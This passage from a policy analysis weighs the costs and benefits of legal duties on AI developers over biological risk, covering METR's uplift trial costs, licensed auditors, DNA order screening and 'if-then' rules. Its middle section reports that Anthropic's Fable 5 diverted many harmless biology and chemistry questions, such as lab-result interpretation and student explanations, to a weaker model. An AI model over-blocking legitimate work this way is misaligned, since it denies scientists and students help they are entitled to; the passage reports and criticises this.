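Premise 6 depends on measurements of costs and benefits, and neither exists in a usable form. The Belfer Center warns that heavy requirements could slow innovation and favour large companies that can afford to comply. This is plausible, but the Center gives no estimate. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what developers spend to meet the EU's duties on severe risk or the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The number of attacks the duties prevent is also unknown, partly because of the uncertainty about uplift.

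The cost of testing is better known. According to METR, the Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, and two leading sets of biology test questions cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Two trials like the Cambridge one each year would cost less than 1% of revenue, even for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold. The company would probably not have to pay for them alone, because most of the cost is fixed and several developers could test their models in one trial.

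Time would be a bigger burden than money. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and developers released four new leading models while the participants were still working. A law requiring a trial before every release would delay each model by months. METR's post proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check how well the quick tests that developers run before release measure models' real ability.

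There is some direct evidence that safeguards hinder legitimate users. When Anthropic released its public model Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent many biology and chemistry requests to an older model instead, according to HLTH (2026). The company thought its existing safeguards were no longer sufficient against well-resourced attackers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad.

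Two months later the company changed the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. The diverted questions had included requests to interpret laboratory results and to explain biology to students. If the company was right that most of the diversions it removed were unnecessary, the original safeguards had caught many harmless questions.

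The 85% reduction that Anthropic announced does not measure how many scientists the diversions affected or how much research those scientists lost. Diverted users still got an answer, but from a weaker model. Anthropic has set up an access programme with the US government for scientists who need the most advanced abilities, but enrolment was not yet open when the company announced the programme in September.

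Anthropic adopted these restrictions under its own policy, so over-blocking can happen without legal duties. A law could make it worse by punishing developers only for blocking too little. A law could also require developers to publish how often they block legitimate questions, which would supply some of the evidence that premise 6 lacks. The quick improvement in Fable 5 supports METR's advice to build safeguards before they become urgent, because developers need to see safeguards in real use to find and correct such errors.

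### Licensed auditors and universal screening

Several proposals would regulate both the models and the physical steps. The Belfer Center's is among the most detailed. For models, it adopts an idea from the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set safety outcomes and license private auditors to achieve them. The auditors would test models, set technical requirements and fine developers that fell short.

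Under the Belfer Center's proposal, developers would have to fund the system but could not choose their auditors or pay them directly. This would remove the incentive to be lenient that auditors have under the Illinois law. The Center compares the danger to that posed by credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis depended on money from the firms whose products they rated. The proposal would also restrict auditors' freedom to take jobs at companies they had audited.

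The Center prefers this system to a government licence for each powerful model because the necessary specialists are scarce and companies can pay them more than agencies can. Private auditors could compete with those companies for specialists. But officials would still need enough expertise to tell a good auditor from a bad one, so the plan only reduces the government's staffing problem.

The Belfer Center also considers compulsory insurance, with lower premiums for developers that have better safeguards. But insurers would first have to price a catastrophe with no track record. After a biological attack, the courts would also have to divide responsibility between the user, the developer and any other company involved, which could take years.

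The Center would require screening of all DNA orders longer than 50 nucleotides, including private ones, and build a central system to connect related orders from different suppliers. Buyers of sensitive laboratory equipment would need approval and would have to register any later transfer. The United States already restricts exports of such equipment to many countries but does not control most domestic purchases. Registering transfers would help track second-hand benchtop synthesizers, which rules on new sales do not cover.

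The two halves of the plan could strengthen each other. If an auditor found that an unreleased model could defeat screening, the auditor could warn NIST in time to update the software. The plan does much less about open-weight models from abroad. The Center proposes an international treaty for those once the United States has its own safeguards, but the models may well arrive before the treaty.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments combine duties on AI developers with measures to help society withstand biological and cyber threats. Developers of the most advanced models would have to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish the results and answer to a government agency. A company's support for duties on itself is some evidence that it can manage them, but not that a smaller competitor could.

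### Rules that wait for evidence

An "if-then" rule specifies in advance what evidence would trigger what response. The National Academies committee recommended this approach for biological AI in 2025. For example, if scientists assembled data that clearly linked the genetic sequences of viruses to the severity of disease, the government would test whether models could use the data to predict or design dangerous traits. If a model exceeded a set threshold, officials would assess the risk and act to reduce it.

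*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) defends the strategy as an alternative to blanket restrictions, which could slow vaccine work because of dangers that never arise. This is a good argument against restricting every biological model now, but a weaker one against duties on developers, because an if-then rule works only if someone notices when its condition is met. The committee gave that job to the Department of Defense and the government's AI testing institute. Neither can easily watch for abilities in private models unless developers have to report them, and the federal reporting duty on biological models ended in January 2025.

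Gathering firm evidence also takes time. The Cambridge trial began in late June 2025, and its results appeared almost eight months later, in February 2026. That is longer than the shortest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. A rule that required proof of uplift from a trial could therefore take effect after a model similar to the one tested was already available to download.

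The trigger could instead be a quicker, less conclusive test, such as whether a model outscores specialists on laboratory problems. Developers of hosted models would then add safeguards as a precaution and relax them if later trials were reassuring. A trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubled success rate would be too small to show that a safeguard is unnecessary. According to METR's post, releasing a model first and running thorough trials later works only when the developer can tighten its safeguards afterwards. For open-weight models, the test and the decision would both have to come before release.
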